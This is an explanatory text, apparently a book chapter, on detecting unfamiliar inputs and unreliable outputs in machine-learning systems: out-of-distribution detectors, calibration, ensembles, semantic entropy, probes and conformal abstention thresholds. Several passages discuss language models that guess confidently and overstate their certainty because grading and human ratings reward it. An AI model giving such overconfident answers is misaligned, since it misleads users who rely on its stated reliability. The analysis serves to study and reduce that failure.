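Smoke changes a picture's appearance but not its correct label, which researchers call a covariate shift. A semantic shift is a change in content that introduces something for which the specialist has no label. A new camera causes a covariate shift for the eye specialist, which may still read the pictures correctly. A disease missing from the specialist's training data is a semantic shift.

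Detectors often react more to appearance than to whether a class is new. To measure this, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 pictures from 637 classes that were new to ImageNet models but similar in style to ImageNet photographs. They compared nine detectors across 13 networks. A simple baseline, which flags pictures when the classifier's highest softmax probability is low, had an AUROC of 0.80. The best detector reached 0.81, while Mahalanobis distance reached 0.65 and nearest-neighbour distance 0.59. The best detector had a larger advantage on another collection of new classes, where appearance was less controlled, reaching 0.90 against the baseline's 0.85.

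Yang and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of change by pairing sketches of familiar objects with photographs of unfamiliar ones. A detector of new content should score the photographs as more foreign, but Mahalanobis distance did so in only 31% of pairs and nearest-neighbour distance in 26%. Even zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich had a large effect on one detector. It rated the original photograph more familiar than 99% of the new-class pictures but the zoomed version more familiar than only 62%, although the classifier still recognised the bird with 98% confidence.

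If the invented service used such a detector, a clinic's new camera could set off a large number of alarms for the nurses, while pictures of an unfamiliar disease could pass without one.

### Near and far cases

Foreign inputs also range from near cases, which share much of their content or style with the training data, to far cases, which share little. Most detectors do better as the content differs more from the training data. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), AUROC rose by nearly 40% for most methods between the smallest and largest changes in content.

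Medical images show a less regular pattern. Gutbrod and colleagues evaluated 24 detectors on three tasks. The table gives the AUROC of four detectors on two of these tasks, classifying cells in tissue slides and recognising surgical instruments. The appearance changes were a different scanner for the slides and smoke for the surgery videos. Near cases included other cancers and other types of operation, and far cases came from different medical fields.

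| Detector | Slides: appearance | Slides: near | Slides: far | Surgery: appearance | Surgery: near | Surgery: far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, features from many layers | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Mahalanobis, final features only | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.38 |
| Highest softmax probability | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

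The detector in the first row had an advantage because it used examples of foreign pictures to set each layer's weight. It also relied heavily on appearance, which the early layers capture well. Its performance dropped sharply when the slides showed a different type of cell but came from the same scanner and institution.

Far cases were not always easier to detect than near ones. In the surgery task, Mahalanobis distance on the final features had an AUROC of 0.76 on near cases but did no better than chance on far ones. In the third task, which used brain scans, both Mahalanobis versions and the nearest-neighbour score reached at least 0.96 in every category. A single average would hide these differences. Methods that did best on everyday photographs also often did poorly on medical images.

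The best detector also depends on the type of network. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores on two main networks. It used a separate image model, rather than human judgement, to sort foreign datasets into near, middle and far groups. With a convolutional network, which scans a picture using small filters, scores based on logits did best on near cases, and scores based on the geometry of the features became more competitive as the distance grew. With a vision transformer, most of the best-performing scores measured how much of an input's features a simplified description of the training features failed to capture.

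Scaling the features to a common length, a known fix for Mahalanobis distance, improved the score in 93% of comparisons on the convolutional network and 61% on the transformer. The scaled version was still rarely in the leading group on the small datasets in the main study. On ImageNet, however, it was the single best score more often than any other, in 34% of comparisons, compared with 6% for the unscaled version.

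Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier connect these differences to how tightly a network's features cluster by class. They could predict a shortlist of detectors for a second convolutional network from measurements of that clustering alone, without any foreign pictures. The best choice on the shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best possible result than always using the strongest single detector. The method did not carry over well to ImageNet models and transformers, where a random shortlist of the same size did about equally well.

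Text classifiers also need testing on different kinds of foreign input. *OpenAutoNLU* (2026), which presents a tool for building such classifiers, tests them on four grades of foreign input. For a classifier trained on questions about drug interactions, these might be a question about side effects, a request for an appointment, a banking query and random gibberish. Recognizing the gibberish as foreign would be little evidence that the system could also recognize the question about side effects. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that further training a language model on familiar text can improve detection.

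### How the training recipe changes detection

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested whether a more accurate classifier also makes foreign inputs easier to detect, as engineers have often assumed. It compared 56 models that used the same network design, ResNet-50, and the same training collection, ImageNet, but different training recipes. It applied 21 detectors to each model and used eight foreign datasets, ranging from similar photographs to handwritten digits and artificial test images.

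Detection improved with accuracy up to 76.2%, the level of the original recipe, with a correlation of 0.38. Many of the less accurate models had trained on adversarial attacks, which lowered their accuracy. Above 76.2%, accuracy was a poor predictor of detection. The correlation there was −0.08, which is too weak to show that accuracy itself harms detection.

Some recipes had much larger effects. AugMix, which trains on distorted versions of each picture, produced a model with 77.6% accuracy and an average AUROC of 0.90. CutMix, which pastes part of one training picture into another and mixes their labels, raised accuracy to 78.6% but had an average AUROC of only 0.80. Krumpl and colleagues found that recipes like CutMix compress the features and narrow the range of the highest logits, so familiar and foreign pictures overlap more.

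Krumpl and colleagues also found that the category of foreign input explained 34% of the variation in AUROC and the particular pairing of model and detector explained 21%, far more than either the model or the detector alone. Some detectors, such as ReAct, did best or nearly best on the original recipe, probably because their developers had designed and tested them on it. ReAct clips unusually large feature values, and newer recipes change those values. Detectors that used distances or broader statistics of the features were generally more stable, and they recommend these detectors for models with heavily customised training. The main study covers only one network design, though a smaller test on vision transformers supported its main findings.

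These methods were stable at detecting foreign pictures but not good at finding mistakes on familiar ones. When Krumpl and colleagues used the scores to separate correct from incorrect answers on ImageNet pictures, nearest-neighbour distance had an average AUROC of 0.63, and GRAM, a stable method based on feature statistics from many layers, performed at chance level. The highest softmax probability reached 0.85.

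## What a specialist's own uncertainty reveals

The highest softmax probability did much better than distance scores at finding mistakes on familiar pictures, even though it often failed to flag unfamiliar ones. A specialist's output therefore contains information that a check on the input lacks. That information depends on whether the specialist chooses a label, estimates a quantity or writes text.

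### Scores from a classifier's logits

Suppose the eye specialist in the invented medical service sorts photographs into three grades of damage, "none or mild", "moderate" and "severe", and gives one picture the logits 4, 2 and 0. The maximum softmax probability is the share that goes to the top label:

max *p* = e⁴ / (e⁴ + e² + e⁰) = 54.6 / 63.0 ≈ 0.87

A monitor can use 1 − 0.87 = 0.13 as its score.

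The energy score uses the same sum but doesn't divide by it:

*E* = −log(e⁴ + e² + e⁰) = −log 63.0 ≈ −4.14

High energy means little evidence for any of the labels. If all three logits were 4 lower, the softmax probabilities would stay the same but the energy would rise to −0.14. The energy score can therefore distinguish the cat from the aeroplane, even though both got 98% confidence earlier. The cat's logits of 7 and 3 give an energy of −7.02, and the aeroplane's logits of 2 and −2 give −2.02.

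Energy is suited to finding inputs that resemble none of the classes, but poorly suited to finding a hard choice between two of them. Suppose another retinal photograph gets the logits 4, 4 and 0. The specialist scores the first two grades equally, and the maximum softmax probability drops to 0.50. But the energy also drops, to −4.70, which makes this picture look safer than the first one. Energy also misses any foreign picture that produces one large logit, as the picture of the itchy eyelid might for "none or mild".

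### Calibration and temperature scaling

A specialist is calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. Of all the pictures it labels with 87% confidence, 87% should have the right label. Engineers check this by sorting answers into groups of similar confidence and averaging the gaps, a figure called expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*_b / *N*) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

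Here *n*_b is the number of answers in group *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose 600 answers average 95% confidence but 90% are correct, and another 400 average 70% confidence but 60% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07, or seven percentage points, and all of it is overconfidence.

Temperature scaling is a simple repair. It divides every logit by the same number *T* before applying softmax:

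*p*_k = e^(*z*_k/*T*) / Σ_j e^(*z*_j/*T*)

With *T* = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the top probability falls from 0.87 to 0.67. Engineers choose the *T* that gives the correct labels the highest overall probability on examples kept out of training. Dividing every logit by the same *T* leaves the top label unchanged, so accuracy stays the same.

Calibration alone does not make a specialist's confidence a useful monitor. A specialist that attached 90% confidence to every answer and was right 90% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help anyone find the wrong answers, and the AUROC would be 0.5. Temperature scaling does little to fix this, because it does not change how inputs rank by confidence when there are two classes and usually changes the ranking only slightly when there are more.

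The repair also depends on the examples used to choose *T*. Suppose a clinic changes its cameras, and the specialist now correctly classifies only half of the pictures with logits like these. It still reports 67% confidence, because *T* was chosen for the old cameras and the formula doesn't adjust for the new ones.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task, usually from different random starting values. Engineers measure its uncertainty with entropy, which is zero when a prediction is certain and, for two labels, reaches one bit when the prediction is 50–50:

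*H*(*p*) = −Σ *p*_k log₂ *p*_k

The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is its total uncertainty. The average entropy of the members' individual predictions estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the data. Subtracting this average from the total gives the disagreement between members, which researchers use to measure epistemic uncertainty, the kind that more training data could reduce.

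Take two eye models that each give a probability of diabetic damage.

| Picture | Model 1 | Model 2 | Total (bits) | Noise in the data | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| From an unfamiliar camera | 90% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |

The averaged prediction is 50% in both rows, so the total is the same and only the split distinguishes the two pictures. They call for different responses. A second photograph might resolve the first case, but it would probably not help with the second, where the two models have learned different rules and at least one of them is wrong for this camera.

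A third picture shows the method's weakness. Both models give a 2% probability of damage to a retina that is in fact damaged, so the total uncertainty is only 0.14 bits and the disagreement is zero.

Agreement of this kind is common because members of an ensemble usually share training pictures, labels and network design. If the doctors who labelled the pictures overlooked a subtle kind of bleed, every member learns to overlook it. Suppose five models each misread 10% of pictures. If their mistakes were independent, a majority would be wrong on fewer than 1% of pictures. If they all misread the same pictures, the majority would be wrong on the full 10%, and no disagreement would flag the errors. Real ensembles fall somewhere between, and measuring where requires labelled test cases. Members that differ in data or design are more likely to fail on different cases, although the transformer-based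 Go program shared KataGo's weakness despite its different design.

### Specialists that predict quantities

A specialist that predicts a number, such as a dose or a temperature, has no softmax probabilities, and what counts as failure depends on how large an error its users can tolerate. The usual approach is to treat high epistemic uncertainty as a sign of a large error. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023) showed that this approach can fail even for a curve with a single input.

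Their curve follows *x*² except between 2.25 and 3.01, where it drops by 20. A model with no training points in that gap has no data showing the drop. If it continued the curve, it would predict 6.25 at *x* = 2.5, where the true value is −13.75. In the experiment, uncertainty was low for inputs from 2.2 to 2.7, although the predictions were far from the truth.

Thiagarajan and colleagues distinguish three regimes:

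- In-distribution inputs are ones that could have appeared in the training set.
- Out-of-support inputs come from the same space as the training data but from a part that the training set doesn't cover, such as the gap in the curve or a new combination of familiar features.
- Out-of-distribution inputs come from a different space altogether.

PAGER tries to estimate how risky a prediction is across all three, using two scores from one model. The model is trained with a technique called anchoring, which replaces each input *x* with a randomly chosen training example *r*, called the anchor, and the difference *x* − *r*. For a new input, the model makes several predictions with different anchors, and the spread of those predictions is the uncertainty.

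The second score reverses the roles by making the new input the anchor. The model then predicts the values of training examples whose true values are known. The largest error is the non-conformity score, so computing it doesn't require the new input's true value. For example, if the model predicts 9.5 for a training example whose value is 6.0, the new input scores at least 3.5.

PAGER then sorts a batch of inputs into four levels of expected risk.

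| Uncertainty | Low or moderate non-conformity | High non-conformity |
|---|---|---|
| Low | In-distribution | Low risk |
| Moderate | Low risk | Moderate risk |
| High | Moderate risk | High risk |

The researchers compared PAGER with DEUP, which trains a second model to predict the first one's errors, and with a method that looks only for inconsistent data. One test used predictions of how strongly drugs bind to their targets, with the highest values left out of training. Of the inputs that DEUP placed in the two safest groups, 19% were among the worst-predicted fifth of the whole test set, compared with 7% for PAGER. Sorting at random would give about 20%. PAGER had fewer such misses than either other method on most, but not all, of the benchmarks. Both of its scores were necessary. In a test of predicting how far a picture had been rotated, when either score was used alone, about 13%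 of the inputs rated as moderate or high risk were among the best-predicted fifth. With both scores, the share was 5%.

The faster version of PAGER took 1.6 seconds for 1,000 inputs, while DEUP took 18. PAGER also needs no labelled calibration data, unlike conformal prediction, which turns scores into error guarantees but assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the calibration data.

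PAGER's default groups are relative, however. The lowest quarter of a batch counts as low uncertainty and the highest quarter as high, so some inputs are rated highly uncertain even when every prediction in the batch is good. A system that handles requests one at a time would need fixed limits taken from earlier batches.

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory describes an early use of PAGER in a hybrid system. In a large physics simulation, trained models replace slow calculations at individual time steps. If PAGER detects a failure, the simulation runs the original physics code for that step and then continues. The original code is slow but trustworthy, so a false alarm wastes only computing time.

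### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is one of the few widely used specialists that attach detailed confidence scores to every result. It gives each residue, or unit in the protein chain, a pLDDT score from 0 to 100. The score estimates how well the residue's predicted distances to nearby atoms would match those in an experimentally determined structure. Scores above 90 count as very high and scores below 50 as very low. A low score often means that this part of the protein has no fixed shape.

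A protein may consist of several compact parts joined by flexible links. AlphaFold can predict each part well and still misplace the parts relative to one another. pLDDT would not reveal this error because it covers only the close surroundings of each residue. A second score, the predicted aligned error, estimates errors in relative position. For every pair of residues, it estimates how far the first would be from its true position, in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), if the predicted and true structures were lined up on the second. Biologists who check only pLDDT can mistake an arbitrary arrangement of the parts for a confident prediction.

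AlphaFold learned both scores by comparing its predictions with known structures, so they estimate how well a prediction matches structures like those on record. This can be misleading when a protein changes shape. The human protein 4E-BP2 is largely disordered on its own, but part of it forms a helix when it binds to a partner. AlphaFold predicts the helix with high confidence even for the protein alone, probably because its training data included the bound form. A user asking about the unbound protein would therefore get a high-confidence prediction of the wrong state.

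Errors also occur where no partner is involved. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions with maps from X-ray crystallography. Even some parts predicted with very high confidence disagreed with the maps, both in the overall arrangement of the protein and in local detail. Such differences matter a great deal to someone designing a drug to fit a pocket in the protein's surface, though they may not matter to someone who only wants to know its general shape.

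### Token probabilities and semantic entropy

Suppose the invented service replaces its drug table with a small language model that answers questions about medicines. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for each. The simplest signal of its uncertainty is the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the token probabilities. Longer answers therefore tend to score lower. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12.

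Engineers usually correct for length by taking the geometric mean, which gives 0.9 in both cases. But an average can hide a low probability on the one token that matters. If 19 of the 20 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the remaining one, the dose, has a probability of 0.3, the mean is 0.93, so this answer looks safer than the one with 0.9 throughout.

A deeper problem is that many sentences express the same meaning. A model may split probability between "once a year" and "every twelve months", although a patient would act on both in the same way. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that token probabilities therefore mix variation in wording with real uncertainty about the answer, and cannot separate noise in the data from gaps in what the model has learned.

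Semantic entropy deals with the wording:

1. The system asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens.
2. A second model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other.
3. The system computes the entropy of the groups.

Suppose the drug model answers a question about check-ups ten times. Six answers mean "every year", three mean "every two years" and one means "every six months". The semantic entropy is

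−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 1.30 bits

If all ten had meant "every year", it would have been zero, however much the wording varied.

The method takes far more computation than reading token probabilities. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 comparisons, on top of generating the answers. Long answers require even more computation, because the system has to split them into separate claims and ask several questions about each one. *SeSE* (2025) points out that these steps also introduce assumptions.

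Semantic entropy catches errors like one in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date forms its own group, so the entropy is 1.58 bits, the highest possible for three samples.

The error in the other example is harder to catch. Asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", the same model answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials, but the correct answer is 1. Ten answers split between two values have an entropy of at most one bit, or 0.47 bits if nine of them agree. Either value is below the 1.30 bits in the check-up example, where most of the answers may have been right.

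A model can repeat an error in every sample when the cause is the same each time. It may have learned a popular misconception or an outdated guideline from its training data, it may make the same reasoning mistake each time, or the prompt may contain a false statement. Farquhar and colleagues, who developed the version of semantic entropy that *SeSE* uses for comparison, excluded such errors from the start and aimed to detect only answers that vary arbitrarily. The opposite mistake happens with open questions, where correct answers can differ. If ten samples each name a different correct symptom of diabetes, the entropy is still at its maximum.

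Recent variants are designed to get more information from the same samples. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) lets an answer belong partly to several groups, and adjusts the score when the largest group has weak support or its members differ widely, two patterns that tend to accompany errors under distribution shift. These variants still depend on the answers differing, so they cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

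### Stated confidence and probes

Asking the model how sure it is takes the least compute of any method. A system can ask for a number with each claim or after the answer is complete. It can also show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

Evidence on how reliable a specialist's own uncertainty is remains mixed. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites findings that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says models systematically overestimate their chance of being right, and attributes this partly to training on human ratings, since raters often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one. Both can be true, because a short list of options is an easier test than free text, and later training can damage a model's earlier calibration.

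A model's stated confidence also may not match its internal probabilities. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities and semantic entropy, using Qwen2.5-14B on several classification tasks. It concluded that token probabilities and entropy reflect different aspects of reliability, so a system that replaces one with the other to save compute also changes what it measures.

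A probe bypasses the text. It is a small classifier that takes the model's activations, the numbers its inner layers compute while it produces an answer, and estimates the chance that the answer is wrong:

*p*(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

Here *h* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are weights that engineers fit using answers already marked right or wrong. Once fitted, a probe adds almost no computation and needs only one answer. But it needs access to the model's internals, which companies that sell a model as an online service seldom give.

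Probes can in principle catch an error that repeats in every sample. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2024) reports cases where a model's activations encoded the correct answer even though the model consistently wrote a wrong one. But probes fitted to one dataset often failed on others, and transferred mainly between tasks that require similar skills.

A later comparison is more encouraging. Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to spot invented names, dates and citations in long answers. On Llama 3.3 70B, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for semantic entropy. They also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they had not been trained on such problems.

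The two results leave open how well a given probe will work on inputs unlike its training examples. A probe learns from labelled examples, as a specialist does, so it has its own training distribution. If the invented service trained a probe on questions about common medicines, it would have to test the probe separately on questions about rare ones before relying on it there.

### How often leading models guess

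These signals would matter less if language models declined to answer when they lacked the facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often they decline, using difficult factual questions from fields such as health, law and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as a model's wrong answers divided by all its responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals.

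| Model | Hallucination rate | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, maximum effort | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, maximum effort | 59% | November 2026 |

The October figures come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November figures from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

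The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% does not mean that 59% of all its answers are wrong. A model that refused every question would have a rate of zero. The firm therefore also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones and ignores refusals. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, which implies that it gets about 12% of them wrong, or more than half of those it did not answer correctly. Gemini 4 Argon answers about 48% correctly but gets only 2% wrong.

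Whether Fable or Argon would make the better specialist depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, Fable is well ahead. Argon overtakes it once the harm is a little more than three times the good, as it may well be for a question about drug doses.

### Why training and grading reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues trace guessing to two stages of development. The first is pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of plausible errors. A language model can take this test if every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability counts as valid. Kalai and colleagues proved that

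error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when recognising − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

where |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of valid statements and of plausible errors, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is about 0.003. If a model misjudges 10% of the test and *δ* is 0.01, at least 18.7% of what it writes will be wrong.

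Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining, even if the text contains no errors. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate the text poorly.

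Later training could teach the model to abstain. Kalai and colleagues argue that grading discourages this, because most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the other 40, while the second guesses and gets 10 of them right. The second model wins 70 to 60, despite giving 30 wrong answers. If benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would lose 40 to 60.

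More generally, if a wrong answer loses *c* points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, any guess is worth making. The threshold is 50% with a penalty of one point and 75% with a penalty of three. Kalai and colleagues want the scoring of the most widely used benchmarks changed, because a few extra tests for hallucination would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. Their later paper in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), develops the argument further. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave much the same reason for penalising wrong answers when it launched its own test.

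The mathematics of the first stage is firm, but it concerns models before they receive any training in how to answer questions. The second stage, a claim about what developers optimise for, is harder to test. The spread from 4% to 59% fits that claim, since all of these models went through pretraining and yet some abstain far more than others. The spread shows that language models need not guess frequently, but it does not show that grading is the cause, because the developers also differ in their data and methods. Size is not the deciding factor, as LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has a hallucination rate of only 8%.

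## Setting the threshold at which a system declines to answer

To turn a distance, an energy or a token probability into a decision, engineers must choose the threshold at which the system abstains. This choice trades coverage against selective risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of requests that the specialist answers and selective risk as the error rate among those answers.

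Suppose the eye specialist in the invented medical service has read ten pictures, and a doctor has checked each result. The table sorts the pictures by the specialist's estimate of its chance of error. In each row, the last two columns give the coverage and selective risk if the specialist answers for that picture and those above it.

| Picture | Estimated chance of error | Result | Coverage | Selective risk |
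|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | Correct | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.03 | Correct | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.05 | Correct | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.08 | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.10 | Correct | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.15 | Correct | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 0.20 | Correct | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 0.30 | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.45 | Correct | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.60 | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

These points form a risk-coverage curve when selective risk is plotted against coverage. The risk is zero up to 30% coverage, rises to 25% at the fourth picture, falls to 14% at 70% coverage, and reaches 30% at full coverage, which is the error rate of a specialist that never abstains. If the score ranked the pictures perfectly, all three errors would be at the bottom of the table and the risk would stay at zero up to 70% coverage.

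According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), selective risk falls steadily as coverage falls if the score ranks cases well enough. The score fails this condition here because it ranks the mistake on picture 4 too high. When the specialist answers four pictures instead of seven, its selective risk rises from 14% to 25%.

### Weighing an error against the fallback

Let *p* be the probability that an answer is wrong. Answering costs *p* × *C*_error on average, while abstaining costs *C*_fallback every time. The system should therefore abstain when

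*p* × *C*_error > *C*_fallback, or equivalently *p* > *C*_fallback / *C*_error

The rule goes back to work by C. K. Chow in 1970, as Kotte notes in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026).

If a nurse's review counts as 1 unit of loss and a wrong answer as 4, the threshold is 0.25. The specialist then answers the first seven pictures and a nurse reviews the other three. One of the seven answers is wrong, so the total loss is 7 units, compared with 12 if the specialist answered everything and 10 if a nurse reviewed everything. If a wrong answer counts as 200 units, as a missed case of severe damage might, the threshold drops to 0.005 and all ten pictures go to a nurse.

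If the nurses also misread a share *q* of the pictures they receive, the threshold rises by *q*, because abstaining no longer removes all the risk. This matters most when the fallback is another model. Sun, Wang and colleagues (*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades*, 2026) point out that a later model may have different strengths rather than do better on every input.

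The rule works only if *p* is a real probability. A distance score is not one, and a specialist's stated confidence is often far too high. The language models Kotte tested reported average confidence of 74–97% on datasets where their error rates ranged from 3% to 80%. Engineers can avoid this problem by using labelled cases to set the threshold.

### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns almost any score into a guarantee about errors. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most common version, split conformal prediction. It uses calibration cases, which are labelled cases that developers kept out of training. Suppose the medical service has 100 of them and will accept a 10% error rate:

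1. For each calibration picture, engineers compute a score of one minus the probability that the specialist gave to the correct grade. A high score means that the specialist was badly wrong.
2. They sort the 100 scores from smallest to largest.
3. They take the score at position ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉ as the cutoff, where *n* is the number of calibration cases, *α* is the error allowance and the brackets mean rounding up. Here 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the cutoff is the 91st smallest score.
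4. For each new picture, the system keeps every grade whose score is no higher than the cutoff. These grades form the prediction set.

If the 91st score is 0.80, the set includes every grade with a probability of at least 20%. For a picture with probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, the set has one grade, and the system can answer. For a picture with probabilities of 50%, 50% and 1%, the set has two grades, so the system can send the picture to a nurse.

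The method guarantees that the set contains the correct grade at least 90% of the time. If the new picture comes from the same source as the calibration pictures, its score is equally likely to have any of the 101 possible ranks among theirs. The chance that it ranks in the lowest 91 is 91/101, or 90.1%. Using the 90th score as the threshold would give only 89.1%, which is why the formula includes the extra 1. The guarantee requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the old and new cases is equally likely. It holds even if the specialist is inaccurate, but the sets are then larger and the nurses have more work.

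The 90% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new pictures. With 100 calibration cases, the true figure for a particular set typically differs from the average by about three percentage points. With 1,000 cases, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider enough for most purposes, it usually lies between 88% and 92%.

The guarantee also limits the miss rate across all sets together, so the rate among single-grade sets can be higher. Suppose 600 of 1,000 pictures get one grade and 400 get several, and all 400 larger sets contain the correct grade. The 100 permitted misses then all fall among the 600 pictures that the system answers, so its selective risk is 17%.

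### Controlling the error rate among answers

Conformal risk control extends the method to other kinds of loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) requires only that the loss has an upper limit and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. In one test, the loss was the share of a polyp's pixels that a program missed in pictures of the gut. With a target of 10% and 1,000 calibration pictures, the loss averaged 9.9% over 1,000 random splits of the data.

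The method chooses the least cautious setting *λ* that satisfies

(*n* / (*n* + 1)) · *R*(*λ*) + *B* / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

where *R*(*λ*) is the average loss on the calibration cases and *B* is the largest possible loss. The second term treats the new case as if it suffered that largest loss. With 100 cases, *B* = 1 and *α* = 10%, the average calibration loss may be at most 9.1%. If the loss simply counts sets without the correct label, that allows nine misses in 100, which leads back to the 91st score.

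For abstention, engineers can assign a loss of 1 to each wrong answer. Abstaining more often never raises this loss, so the method applies, but it limits wrong answers as a share of all requests rather than of the answers given. Sun and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 10 of 100 requests and gets two wrong. The error rate is 2% across all requests but 20% for patients who receive an answer.

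Selective risk can rise as the threshold becomes stricter, as it did for the ten pictures, which violates the method's condition. Angelopoulos and colleagues showed that the method can then miss its target by almost any amount. In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) proved a weaker guarantee with an extra error term, which is small if removing one calibration case barely moves the threshold. This is usually true when the score ranks cases well.

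The extra term matters more at low coverage. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) show that it has to be divided by the coverage, so one percentage point becomes ten if the system answers only a tenth of requests. They also construct a case in which an earlier calibration rule for language models exceeds its error target, even though all the data come from one source. Their replacement starts from a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and loosens it by a limited number of calibration cases. On three question-answering benchmarks, it let models answer more questions than the starting threshold did, but the gain was smaller where that threshold had little margin.

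A more direct approach uses a confidence bound. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) picks the largest threshold at which an upper bound on selective risk still meets the target. The simplest bound that Kotte tested adds a margin to the observed error rate:

margin = √(ln(2/*δ*) / (2*n*))

Here *n* is the number of calibration cases that the system answers, and *δ* is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose the system gets 5% of 400 answers wrong. With *δ* = 10%, the margin is 6.1 percentage points, so the bound is 11.1%, which exceeds a 10% target. With 1,000 answers and the same error rate, the margin shrinks to 3.9 points and the bound of 8.9% meets the target.

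More data cannot rescue a specialist that is wrong too often. Suppose its overall error rate is *μ* and a perfect monitor abstains only on wrong answers. If it abstains on a share *a* of requests, the selective risk is (*μ* − *a*)/(1 − *a*). Keeping that at or below *α* requires

*a* ≥ (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

For the ten pictures, with an error rate of 30% and a target of 10%, the minimum abstention rate is 22%. With the real score, the system must abstain on 70% of the pictures to reach the target, because any looser threshold lets picture 4 through.

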